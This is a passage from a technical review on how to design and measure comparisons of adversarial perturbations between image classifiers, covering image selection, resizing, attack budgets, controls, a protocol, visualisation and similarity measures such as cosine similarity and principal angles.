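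Requiring every model to classify an image correctly removes many images. Ozbulak and colleagues used seven networks, and all seven were right on only 19,025 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 38 per cent. The remaining images are easier than average, and adding models strengthens this bias. Models that all classify an image correctly can also differ in confidence. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 may need a smaller perturbation than one that gives it 0.99, so the results should include the starting probabilities.

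The choice among the remaining images also affects the comparison. When Ozbulak and colleagues drew random sets of 1,000 from their 19,025 images, the success rate of transfer between models differed by up to 12.5 per cent from one set to another, and the average L2 norm of the perturbations by up to 1.01. Two models tested on different sets could therefore get different results because of the images alone. For about half of the 19,025 images, ordinary noise or a change of contrast, limited to 38 grey levels per pixel value, changed the label that at least one network gave. On such images, almost any perturbation of that size may seem effective.

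### Models with different input sizes

Two networks may take images of different sizes, such as 224 by 224 and 96 by 96 pixels. Attacking each network at its own size and then resizing one perturbation to match the other destroys fine patterns. Shrinking an image usually replaces groups of pixels with some kind of average. If a perturbation brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour by the same amount, the two changes cancel out in the average, while a broad patch of brightening survives.

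*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) measured the loss using ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, and PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Images given to the network at 96 by 96 pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.42% |
| Perturbed at 224 by 224, then shrunk | 46.00% |
| Shrunk first, then perturbed at 96 by 96 | 0.30% |

Shrinking removed most of the perturbation's effect and also changed the pattern that remained. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that repeated averaging made the values of perturbations on 512 ImageNet images look more and more like Gaussian noise. Some of the signal survives, since *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) found that enlarging a perturbation enough restored its effect on a network that shrinks its input and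 then scales it back up.

A better method attacks one master image through each model's own resizing and cropping, so that all the perturbations have the same shape. But the preprocessing can also affect the perturbations. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for ResNet-50, which resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. The network never receives the outer 23 per cent of the area, so its perturbation has a blank border. A comparison should cover only the region that all the models receive.

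The resizing method can also affect the perturbation, though more subtly. Common algorithms use only a few of the original pixels when they shrink a large image. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) exploits this to make a picture of a sloth turn into a shark when a widely used library shrinks it with default settings. The skipped pixels have a gradient of zero, so a perturbation computed through the resizing step can form a regular grid of dots unrelated to what the model learned. Using the same resizing method for all the models, preferably one that averages over every pixel, removes this difference between them. It may also lower a model's ordinary accuracy if the model was trained on images resized another way, so accuracy needs to be checked.

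When models use different resolutions, the comparison also depends on how perturbation size is measured. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained separate networks on the same photographs at four resolutions, using the same training and test split. For each network, they found the mean squared change that was enough to mislead it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that sorts pictures of vegetable seeds, this fell from 0.000242 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 by 400. The square roots correspond to typical changes of about 4.0 and 1.7 grey levels per pixel value. But the L2 norm of the whole change rose from about 1.7 to 4.6, because the larger image has 39 times as many values. The high-resolution network therefore seems easier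 to mislead when judged by mean squared change, but harder when judged by L2 norm.

Dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the typical change per value, which is easier to compare across resolutions. Resolution still affects the models themselves, so researchers should train both at the same resolution where possible.

### Fixed budget or fixed effect

In a fixed-budget comparison, every model's perturbation has the same allowed size. For each model $m$, the attack solves

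$$\delta_m = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \log p_t^{(m)}(x+\delta)$$

with the same $\epsilon$, and the comparison is between the probabilities or success rates that the models reach. This design shows how far a change of a given size can move each model.

A fixed-effect comparison pushes every model to the same output change and compares the perturbations needed:

$$\epsilon^*_m = \min \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{subject to model } m \text{ giving } x+\delta \text{ the label } t$$

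This shows how much and what kind of change each model needs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives both the worst-case loss within a perturbation budget and the average or median smallest distance to an adversarial example as standard definitions of robustness.

The four-pixel classifier shows how fixed-budget and fixed-effect comparisons differ. Its target margin began at −1.2, and it needed a change of 0.15 in every pixel. Suppose a second classifier starts at the same margin but has weights half as large. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, both attacks produce the same perturbation, but it raises the first classifier's margin to +0.4 and the second's only to −0.4, so one attack succeeds and the other fails. A fixed-effect comparison shows that both classifiers need the same pattern, at 0.15 for the first and 0.30 for the second, which is more informative about what the models respond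 to.

In deep networks, a perturbation's pattern can change as its size increases. A budget of 8/255 may be many times larger than necessary to make a standard model predict the target class, and the attack uses the excess to raise a probability that is already near one. At the same budget, an adversarially trained model may still not predict the target. Differences between the two perturbations would then reflect the stage of the attack as well as the models.

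The choice of budget can determine which model looks more robust. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models by their accuracy under attack. Varying the L2 budget moved 17 of the CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in the ranking, and varying the L-infinity budget moved every ImageNet model by at least two. They recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, because the curves of two models can cross. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the same advice.

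A fixed-effect comparison avoids choosing a budget, but the measured $\epsilon^*_m$ is only an upper bound, like accuracy under attack, so a poor attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The effect must also mean the same thing for every model. Changing the label to the target is therefore a better criterion than reaching a probability of 0.9, which depends on the scale of a model's logits.

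Finally, the perturbations will differ in size, and a larger one may affect any model more. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that one attack may transfer better than another simply because it changes the image more.

One can find the minimal size by running PGD repeatedly and adjusting the budget by bisection. The search starts with one budget that fails and one that succeeds, tries a value between them, and replaces whichever budget gave the same result. It repeats this until the two budgets are close enough.

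### How the design reversed a result

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used both designs on the same models. It examines flyvis, a network that imitates the visual system of a fruit fly. The developers of flyvis based its wiring on a map of the connections between real neurons, then trained its remaining parameters on film clips to estimate the direction and speed of motion. Dhawan used the 50 trained copies they had released. For comparison, Dhawan trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the most common type of image network, on the same task, in three sizes with five random seeds each. All the models received light values at the same 721 points, so a limit on the change at each point was comparable between the two families.

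The models output a direction of motion instead of a label. Dhawan showed them moving stripes and used PGD to turn the output direction by more than 90 degrees. Every attack had 60 steps, each a tenth of the budget in size. Dhawan found the smallest successful budget to within 10 per cent by bisecting between 0.002 and 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, which takes about six rounds. Dhawan left out cases in which a model got the direction of the original stripes wrong.

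The fly models needed perturbations of 0.21 to 0.27 times the contrast of the stripes. The smallest CNNs, which have as many parameters as flyvis, needed only 0.13 to 0.14 at the two contrasts where Dhawan tested all five seeds. The larger CNNs needed 0.15 to 0.25. The fly's wiring might have seemed to double the required perturbation if the smallest CNNs had been the only comparison, but most of the gap disappeared with larger CNNs.

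Dhawan then tried each perturbation on the other models, using all 50 fly models and six CNNs, two of each size. The table gives the share of perturbations that also reversed the direction in another model.

| Size of the perturbation | Between fly models | Between CNN seeds of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Each source model's own minimal size | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| The same fixed bound for all | 0.61 | 0.50 |

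At the minimal sizes, perturbations transferred about half as often between fly models as between CNNs, but at the fixed bound they transferred more often between fly models than between CNNs. A researcher who used only one design could have concluded that either family's members share more weaknesses, depending on which design they chose.

It makes sense that both rates rose. A perturbation of minimal size only just reverses its source model's output, so it fails on any model that needs a slightly larger one. The fixed bound was 0.32 times the contrast, well above what most of the models needed. This doesn't explain why the rate for the fly models rose more.

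The CNN rates come from very little data. Each of the three sizes had two seeds, giving six ordered pairs in all. Each pair was tested at two contrasts and in two directions of motion, for 24 outcomes, so the rates of 0.29 and 0.50 represent 7 and 12 successes. Even if the outcomes were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 0.15 to 0.49 and 0.31 to 0.69. The fly models' rates lie at the edge of one interval and inside the other. Dhawan treats the rates as descriptive only, because there were so few CNN pairs and the order changed with the size of the perturbation. The two families also differ in ways other than wiring, such as length of training, so the experiment can't show that wiring caused any difference between them.

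Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, keep only the direction of the source model's perturbation and scale it until the other model makes a mistake. The shorter the perturbation needed, the better the direction works on that model. Since some models are easier to mislead than others, they compare this length with the length a direct attack on the same model needs.

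### Controls and baselines

Two models will differ somewhat even in a carefully matched comparison. Controls show how large a difference to expect from causes other than the one under study.

Attacking one model from two random starts is a control that measures the variation due to the attack. Mądry and colleagues showed with random starts that this variation can be large. If the perturbations of two models are at least as similar as two from the same model, they provide no evidence that the models differ. Averaging over several starts makes the comparison more sensitive. Scionis and colleagues added five random starts to their basic attacks and published the seed of each.

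Networks with the same design and training data still differ if their random seeds give them different starting weights or a different order of training images. In Dhawan's study, the input gradients of CNNs of the same size had an average cosine similarity of −0.08, so they were no more alike than unrelated directions. At full contrast, one of the two seeds of each size resisted every perturbation up to the limit of 0.5, while the other failed at 0.25, 0.30 or 0.50. Someone who compared only one pair of networks could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of architecture or data.

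Random noise with the same norm as the perturbation shows whether the size of the change alone is enough to affect the model. In 660 trials, Dhawan added uniform noise as large as the minimal adversarial perturbation, and it never reversed a model's answer. Randomly shuffling the perturbation's pixels is a stricter test because it keeps all their values, and therefore the norms, but destroys their arrangement. If the shuffled version works equally well, the arrangement doesn't matter.

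Most adversarial perturbations pass these tests easily, so Dhawan also used a handmade perturbation, faint stripes moving the opposite way. The stripes had to be about twice as strong as the computed perturbation for the fly models and the larger CNNs, and about four times as strong for the smallest CNNs at most contrast levels. This suggests that the smallest CNNs have weaknesses that simple opposing motion doesn't exploit.

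The models should be trained on the same number of images and for the same number of steps. If one model learned from 10,000 images and another from 1,000, their perturbations may differ because of the amount of data rather than its content. The bottle classifiers of Jackson and colleagues had training sets of unequal size. Training another copy of the first model on 1,000 images drawn at random from its 10,000 solves this problem, and comparing that copy with the original shows the effect of the amount of data.

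These controls can be combined into one figure. Let $D$ be any measure of how much two models' perturbations differ, averaged over the same images and targets. For several seeds each of recipes A and B, compute

$$\Delta = \bar{D}_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{D}_{AA} + \bar{D}_{BB}\right)$$

where $\bar{D}_{AB}$ is the average over pairs with one model from each recipe, and the other two terms are averages over pairs of seeds within a recipe. If the recipe makes no difference, $\Delta$ should be close to zero.

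A permutation test checks whether the result could be due to chance. It splits the models into two equal groups in every possible way, ignoring their recipes, and computes $\Delta$ for each split. With two seeds per recipe there are only three possible splits, so the true one has a one in three chance of giving the largest $\Delta$ even if the recipes are equivalent. With three seeds the chance is one in ten, and with four it is one in 35, or about 3 per cent. A claim about recipes therefore needs at least four seeds per recipe to meet the usual 5 per cent standard. Adding images cannot make up for missing seeds, because it does not increase the number of models compared.

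### A protocol

The numbers below are reasonable minimums, not established standards. Using 100 images, five targets, five starts and eight models gives 20,000 cases, and six rounds of bisection per case require 120,000 PGD runs. If that is too much compute, it is better to cut targets or starts than seeds.

1. State the question and the claim it could support. With one trained copy of each model, the claim can cover only those copies.
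2. Report each model's architecture, training data, number of training images and steps, and ordinary accuracy. Train at least four seeds per recipe.
3. Use at least 100 images that every model classifies correctly, and preferably 1,000. Report how many images qualified, how the selection worked, and each model's starting probabilities. Repeat the analysis on random halves of the set.
4. Draw five target labels per image at random before the attacks, and use them for every model. Report the failures for each model.
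5. Attack one master image through each model's full preprocessing. Report the resolution, the resizing method and the region that all the models receive.
6. Give the objective, optimiser, step size, number of steps, stopping rule and clipping range. Confirm for every model that doubling the steps changes little.
7. Run five random starts per model, image and target, and publish the seeds.
8. For the fixed-effect comparison, report the median minimal size and its spread, the precision of the search, and the norm, with the L2 norm also given per pixel value. Record a failed search as "above the limit" instead of dropping it.
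9. For the fixed-budget comparison, use at least three budgets and report the results at each. Say so if the order of the models changes.
10. Test ten noise patterns and ten shuffled copies at the size of each perturbation.
11. Report the differences between starts, between seeds and between recipes side by side, with $\Delta$ and the permutation test.
12. Publish the code, the image names, the target list and the altered images in a lossless format.

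## Reading the perturbations and measuring how they differ

To look at a perturbation, a researcher has to shift its values, because some are negative, and amplify them. The shift and amplification settings can create or hide differences between models, so the researcher needs to choose them as carefully as the attack settings.

### Displaying a perturbation

The usual picture shows no change as mid-grey, increases as lighter and decreases as darker. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the displayed value is

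$$v = 128 + k\,\delta$$

limited to the range from 0 to 255. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, use $k = 10$, so a pixel value that the attack raised by 5 levels appears as 178. Changes of more than about 12.7 levels come out as pure black or white. With their budget of 15 levels, changes of 13 and 15 therefore look the same. Setting $k$ to 127 divided by the budget avoids this.

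All the models in a comparison need the same $k$. Plotting software often stretches each picture separately, so that its lowest value becomes black and its highest white. A perturbation that changes values by at most 2 levels then looks as strong as one that changes them by 40, and a single extreme pixel turns the rest of its picture a flat grey. Stretching also moves the zero point, so if the changes run from −2 to +6, unchanged areas appear dark grey, as if the attack had darkened them. When a shared $k$ leaves one model's perturbation invisible, a second row of pictures can show each perturbation divided by its own L2 norm, with the factor printed beside it.

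Averaging the three colour channels into one grey picture hides changes of colour. If an attack raises red by 6 levels and lowers blue by 6, the average change is zero. Three grey pictures, one for each channel, show both changes.

Clipping lets white pixels only get darker and black ones only get lighter, so it adds a faint negative of the original image to the perturbation. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) show this with a photograph of a lemon, whose outline and colours were clearer in the clipped perturbation. They left clipping out of their experiments so that any resemblance to the original image had to come from the networks. In a comparison, the negative appears in every model's perturbation and makes the models look more alike than they are. Leaving out pixels that were close to black or white in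 the original image removes most of the negative.

Adding the amplified perturbation to the image shows which part of the object changed, but the image's own edges and textures can hide faint changes. Showing the perturbation alone on a grey background avoids this but doesn't show where on the object the changes fall. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes Perturber, a browser tool that lets the user move between the two views. It runs two networks side by side on a rendered scene, such as a dog or a fire engine. The user chooses a target label, a budget and a norm, and each click adds one PGD step of an eighth of the budget. A slider fades the perturbation in over the scene while the predictions and the activity of selected inner units update. The user can also fade out the scene to leave only the perturbation.

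Five machine learning researchers tried the tool, three of them co-authors of the paper. Two noticed that an adversarially trained network seemed very sensitive to the background. Sietzen and colleagues then tested this on a different architecture, using photographs with backgrounds chosen to mislead. The adversarially trained network classified 12.3 per cent correctly and the standard one 22.3 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for random guessing. Another participant expected a network trained on painting-like images to be unusually sensitive to blur, but it wasn't on the chosen scene. Looking at pictures is a quick way to find hypotheses, which then need to be tested with measurements.

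### A second four-pixel model

The four-pixel classifier had weight differences $u = (3, -1, 2, -2)$ between the target label and the other label. Suppose a second model has $u' = (-1, 3, 2, 2)$ and a constant of −4.2. For the same grey image, it also has a target margin of −1.2 and a target probability of 0.23.

The two models are equally sensitive, so comparing only the sizes of their perturbations would not distinguish them. The magnitudes of the weight differences sum to 8 in both, so both reach a tie when every pixel changes by 0.15. The L2 norms of $u$ and $u'$ are also the same, $\sqrt{18}$ or 4.24, so the shortest perturbation has length 0.28 for both.

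The patterns are very different and match only at the third pixel, which both brighten. The first model's successful perturbation was $(0.2, -0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$, which raised its target probability to 0.60. The same perturbation changes the second model's margin by $0.2 \times (-1 - 3 + 2 - 2) = -0.8$, which lowers the margin to −2.0 and the target probability to 0.12.

Deep networks allow the same separation of size and pattern as long as the changes are small. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, derive the shortest perturbation for a network that is approximately linear near the image. If $w$ is the input gradient of the new label's logit minus that of the old one, and $m$ is the amount by which the old label leads, it is

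$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\, w$$

The perturbation's length is $m / \lVert w \rVert_2$, which depends on the model's confidence and its sensitivity. The perturbation points in the direction of $w$, and the measures below compare this direction between models.

### How much of the change falls in one region

If a researcher suspects that a model uses a particular part of the image, such as a logo or the background, the simplest measure is that region's share of the squared perturbation:

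$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} \delta_i^2}{\sum_{i} \delta_i^2}$$

where $M$ is the set of pixel values in the region. A perturbation spread evenly over the image gives each region a share equal to its share of the area. A logo that covers 4 per cent of the image and has 20 per cent of the squared change is therefore five times overrepresented. The researcher should mark the region before seeing any perturbations, because almost any picture has a bright patch somewhere.

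This measure needs L2 perturbations because sign steps change every pixel by the same amount. In the four-pixel example, the first pixel's share is 9/18, or 50 per cent, for the first model and 1/18, or 6 per cent, for the second. With sign steps, it is 25 per cent for both.

Two perturbations can have the same share of their squared change in the same pixels but different patterns. The first two pixels have 10/18 of the squared change for both models, but the first model's perturbation brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, while the second model's does the reverse.

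Testing how the region affects the model is more informative than measuring its share of the perturbation. The researcher keeps the part of the perturbation inside the region, sets the rest to zero and gives the altered image to the model. Menn and colleagues did this with outlines of the main object in 200 ImageNet photographs. They used untargeted perturbations averaged over many networks and set every value to the same size, 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four test networks correctly classified 81.8 per cent of the original photographs. The part inside the outline lowered this to between 32 and 37 per cent, depending on the attack method, and the part outside lowered it to between 61 and 69 per cent, even though the background was the larger area. In a version without added noise, making the background part five times stronger still left accuracy above 61 per cent.

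### Coarse and fine patterns

A perturbation can consist of broad patches, of detail that changes from one pixel to the next, or of a mixture. The two-dimensional Fourier transform separates them by writing each colour channel as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. If $\hat\delta_{kl}$ is the strength of the wave with $k$ cycles across the image and $l$ cycles down it, a band of frequencies $B$ has the share

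$$E_B = \frac{\sum_{(k,l)\in B} |\hat\delta_{kl}|^2}{\sum_{k,l} |\hat\delta_{kl}|^2}$$

The total squared strength of the waves is proportional to the total squared perturbation, so the shares of all the bands add up to one.

With the four pixels in a row, only three frequencies are possible. The shortest perturbations of the two models divide among them as follows.

| Model | Same change in every pixel | One cycle over the row | Alternating from pixel to pixel |
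|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.6% | 5.6% | 88.9% |
| Second | 50.0% | 27.8% | 22.2% |

The first model responds mostly to contrast between neighbouring pixels. The second responds largely to overall brightness.

Even random noise has most of its energy at high frequencies, because there are more of them. In an image 224 pixels wide, waves with fewer than 28 cycles account for only about 5 per cent of the energy of uniform noise. A perturbation with 20 per cent of its energy in that band is therefore unusually coarse, even though most of its energy is at higher frequencies. Sign steps also add high frequencies, because they turn a gradual change from negative to positive into a sharp edge.

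Adding up the energy over all directions gives a simple curve for each model, but it hides regular stripes. These appear in the full two-dimensional spectrum as a peak at one frequency and one direction.

Sietzen and colleagues cite a finding by Yin and colleagues that standard networks are very sensitive to high-frequency changes, while adversarially trained networks resist those changes but are sensitive to low-frequency ones. A difference between two models' perturbation spectra may therefore reflect how the models were trained more than which objects or shortcuts they learned.

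### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The cosine similarity compares two perturbations pixel by pixel and ignores their sizes:

$$\cos(\delta_A, \delta_B) = \frac{\delta_A \cdot \delta_B}{\lVert \delta_A \rVert_2 \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert_2}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. For the two four-pixel models, $u \cdot u' = -3 - 3 + 4 - 4 = -6$, so the cosine is −6/18 = −1/3. The sign perturbations have a cosine of −1/2, so a cosine is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated with it.

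For linear models, the cosine also predicts how one model's perturbation affects another. An L2 perturbation of length $\epsilon$ computed on model A changes model B's margin by $\epsilon \lVert u_B \rVert_2$ times the cosine. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.28 changes B's margin by $0.28 \times 4.24 \times (-1/3) = -0.4$.

The cosine between two random perturbations with $n$ independent values varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0026 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. A cosine of 0.02 is nearly eight standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The overlap is still tiny, because only 0.04 per cent of one perturbation's squared length (the squared cosine) lies along the other.

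A standard deviation of 0.0026 is too low for smooth perturbations, because neighbouring values are not independent. If each perturbation consisted of uniform blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, with the same change in all three channels, it would have only 784 independent values. The cosine between two unrelated perturbations would then have a standard deviation of 0.036, so a cosine of 0.02 would be unremarkable. A more realistic baseline is the cosine between model A's perturbation for each image and model B's for a different image and target label. These mismatched pairs are just as smooth as the real ones. Subtracting each channel's mean before computing the cosine prevents a high value for two perturbations that only make the whole image brighter.

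The cosine can also fail to show a real similarity. Two models may respond to the same fine texture at positions one pixel apart, and shifting an alternating pattern by one pixel flips its sign. The cosine is then −1, although the frequency shares are identical.

Even repeated attacks on the same model rarely give a cosine near 1. Menn and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with three methods and compared the results inside the object's outline, where the average cosines between methods were only 0.13 to 0.31. A cosine of 0.05 between two models may thus be a substantial part of what is attainable. If the variation between runs is independent, dividing by the agreement within each model corrects for it:

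$$\frac{\cos(\delta_A, \delta_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(\delta_A, \delta_A')\,\cos(\delta_B, \delta_B')}}$$

where $\delta_A'$ and $\delta_B'$ come from second runs with other random starts. If the agreement within each model is 0.20, a cosine of 0.05 between the models becomes 0.25. The correction becomes unstable when two runs on one model hardly agree, as in the experiment by Mądry and colleagues. In that case it is better to average many runs for each model first.

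### Comparing sets of directions

A single perturbation gives one direction in which the model is sensitive, and there may be many others. Liu and colleagues point out that each gradient step in an attack is a combination of the logits' gradients. For an ImageNet classifier, the step therefore lies in a subspace with at most 1,000 dimensions, while the input has 150,528. That subspace changes with the image, and steps that use only the gradient's sign leave it, but close to the original image it contains every direction that affects the output.

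To compare two models' subspaces, start with the Jacobian of each model, whose rows are the gradients of its outputs. A singular value decomposition turns the rows into directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how strongly a small step along each changes the outputs. The first $k$ directions become the columns of the matrices $V_A$ and $V_B$. The singular values of $V_A^\top V_B$ are then the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the pair already found, and so on. The average of the cosines measures the whole overlap:

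$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k} \cos\theta_l$$

Suppose one four-pixel model responds mainly to the first pixel and slightly to the second, and another responds mainly to the third and slightly to the second. Their most sensitive directions are at right angles, so comparing only those would miss the second pixel, which both models respond to. The principal angles between the planes spanned by each model's two pixels are 0 and 90 degrees, with an average cosine of 0.5. The angle of 0 comes from the shared pixel.

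A third measure, which lies between these two, is the share of model A's most sensitive direction, $v_{A,1}$, that lies in model B's subspace. This share equals $\lVert V_B^\top v_{A,1} \rVert_2^2$. Each of the three measures has its own chance level. For random subspaces with $k = 50$ and ImageNet-sized images, the share would be about 0.0003 and the average cosine of the principal angles about 0.015.

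Principal angles don't capture the sign of a change, because a singular vector and its negative describe the same line. The two four-pixel models would score +1/3, even though a step that moves toward the target in one model moves away from it in the other. Comparing targeted perturbations therefore also requires the ordinary cosine. Principal angles also count all $k$ directions equally, although the last of them may have almost no effect on the model.

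### Networks that predict the brain equally well

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, applied these measures to 14 trained image networks, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers. They fitted a linear readout to each network to predict brain activity in scans of four people looking at photographs. The scans covered three brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. They fitted the readouts on 485 photographs and tested them on 515 others. All 14 networks predicted the responses about equally well, so the networks were hard to distinguish by this ordinary test.

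They then looked for the changes to a photograph that would most alter the predicted response within an L2 budget of 5, or about 3 grey levels per pixel value. The networks differed far more in sensitivity to these perturbations than in accuracy. Shuffled perturbations of the same size had little effect. L-infinity budgets gave nearly the same sensitivities, with a correlation of 0.97, although the order of the networks changed slightly.

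To compare the patterns, McNeal and Ratan Murty selected the 50 most reliable measurement points in each brain region and computed the Jacobian of each network's predicted responses at those points. The most sensitive directions of different standard networks had a cosine near zero. The average cosine of the principal angles between their subspaces was low, and very little of one network's leading direction lay in another's subspace. A single gradient step computed on one network also had little effect on the others. The networks could therefore predict the same brain data accurately without being sensitive to the same image changes.

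The perturbations of four adversarially trained networks overlapped more with one another than those of the standard networks did. Some of the extra overlap could come from shared architecture, because all four were versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, while the standard networks had many different designs. Comparing several standard ResNet-50s trained with different random seeds would show how much. It would also show whether the near-zero cosines between standard networks come from their different designs or would appear even between copies of the same design.

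Recordings from monkeys independently support the idea that equally accurate networks can differ in this way. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that predicted the activity of neurons in a visual area almost equally well. Image changes computed on the adversarially trained network controlled the neurons' actual responses much better. These changes strengthened object contours, such as face-like curves, while those from the standard network mostly altered textures, such as fur.

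Studies differ on whether adversarial training makes networks less accurate at predicting brain responses. McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty found that it did in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI* (2024). The 2025 study describes networks with and without adversarial training as similarly accurate.

### Why one perturbation looks like noise

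A single perturbation from a standard ImageNet network usually looks like coloured static. Menn and colleagues suggest that this is because the network's gradient is noisy and because each network has learned only some of an object's features, so its perturbation contains only fragments of a recognisable pattern. If the noise differs between networks and the fragments complement each other, averaging the perturbations from many networks should show the pattern.

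They tested this with 270 ImageNet networks and 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 classes. For each photograph, they made ten copies per network with faint random noise, ran an untargeted attack on every copy, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. The averages looked like negatives of the photographed objects, with one showing the outline of a shark, so adding an average to its photograph lowered the contrast of the object's main features.

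To check that other people saw the same thing, Menn and colleagues reversed the sign of the averaged perturbations, adjusted their brightness and contrast, and asked participants to choose among the 20 class names. Twelve people labelled each set of 50 pictures. Excluding the best and worst scores in each set, average accuracy was 80.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. A separate network, VGG-16, identified 56 per cent of the averaged perturbations made with repeated sign steps, but only 5.5 per cent of those computed on a single network.

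A simple calculation shows why so many networks help. Suppose every perturbation is the sum of a common pattern and an independent remainder, and two single perturbations have a cosine of $c$. Two separate averages of $m$ perturbations then have a cosine of

$$\frac{mc}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

With $c = 0.01$ and $m = 270$, this is 0.73. A shared pattern too weak to see in one perturbation would dominate the average. Menn and colleagues also found that the cosines between attack methods rose with averaging, from 0.13–0.31 for one network to 0.40–0.58 for averages over networks without added noise and 0.43–0.64 for averages with added noise.

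The part of a perturbation that averaging removes does affect the network it was computed on. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 with repeated sign steps lowered its accuracy from 83 per cent to zero. Averaged perturbations scaled to the same size lowered it to 13 per cent, but they were much more effective than the unaveraged ones on three other networks. Averaging over models therefore removes the differences that a comparison of models is meant to find. It is better to average over noisy copies of the image, random starts, or several seeds of one training recipe, and to compare those averages between recipes.

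Averaging across networks works less well for targeted perturbations than for untargeted ones. Menn and colleagues obtained recognisable changes when the two labels were closely related. Turning a hen into a cock gave it a larger, redder crest, and turning a Siamese cat into a tiger made its fur more orange and its stripes stronger. They showed only these two examples and did no recognition test on them. When the labels are less closely related, the image can be changed in many ways. Different networks turned a car into a snake differently, for example, and their changes tended to cancel out. Pictures meant for visual inspection, unlike measurements, are therefore better made with a target close to the original label.

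Later work has found readable changes without averaging separate perturbations. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier that combines several resolutions of the same image. Targeted attacks on it turned a pear into an obvious apple and a cloud into a mountain, but with a perturbation budget of 128/255, sixteen times the usual one for small images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use features of the data from other kinds. According to the paper, those that use such features should keep their effect after the random changes used in training, such as shifts or flips, so applying these changes to the altered image is a simple way to check any pattern that seems meaningful.

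### Patterns for a whole class

Another method keeps the model fixed and averages over images instead of models. Akhtar and colleagues argue that a perturbation for one image contains too much information about that image to describe the classifier, so they compute a single perturbation that makes the model assign the same target label to many images of one class. Each step uses the average gradient towards the target over a random batch of these images, plus a term that keeps images of other classes correctly labelled.

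Akhtar and colleagues tested ten random pairs of source class and target label on four ImageNet networks, with the perturbations' size limited to 15 grey levels. On average, the perturbations produced the target label for 71 to 86 per cent of new images of the source class, depending on the network. They also produced it for 24 to 37 per cent of images from other classes, so they were only partly specific to the source class. When the size limit was removed, different runs gave different perturbations, but the same shapes typical of the target appeared repeatedly.

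Comparisons of targeted perturbations between models have to use the same source and target classes, because the perturbation's size can depend on the direction of the change. On MobileNet-V2, turning airships into school buses required a perturbation with an L2 length of about 3,900 on the 0 to 255 scale, while turning school buses into airships required about 6,600.

To make their clearest pictures, Akhtar and colleagues started from varied photographs and repeatedly filtered the perturbation, keeping and amplifying the regions that most activated the network's later layers. The results look much more like objects, but part of that clarity comes from the filter. A comparison of models would therefore have to apply the same filter to every model and also show the unfiltered perturbations.

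Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, object that perturbations computed over many images exploit weak spots that the network never learned properly. Instead of changing pixel values freely, they copy pixels from a real photograph, the canvas $x_c$, onto images $x_n$ of other classes:

$$\tilde{x} = m * x_c + (1 - m) * x_n$$

The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The search adjusts these values to raise the target's log likelihood, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero, and then keeps only the pixels with the highest values. Patterns covering 5 per cent of the image made ResNet-50 output the target label about 60 per cent as often as real images of that class did, on average over ten CIFAR-10 classes and 50 ImageNet classes.

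The patterns contained recognisable shapes, but their colours came from the canvas. On ImageNet, different canvases gave quite different patterns. When Zhao, Ma and colleagues let the search alter the canvas as well, the ImageNet patterns lost their recognisable shapes and the selected pixels were mostly in the corners. This supports their concern about free optimisation, although their own perturbations over many CIFAR-10 images did contain parts of the objects.

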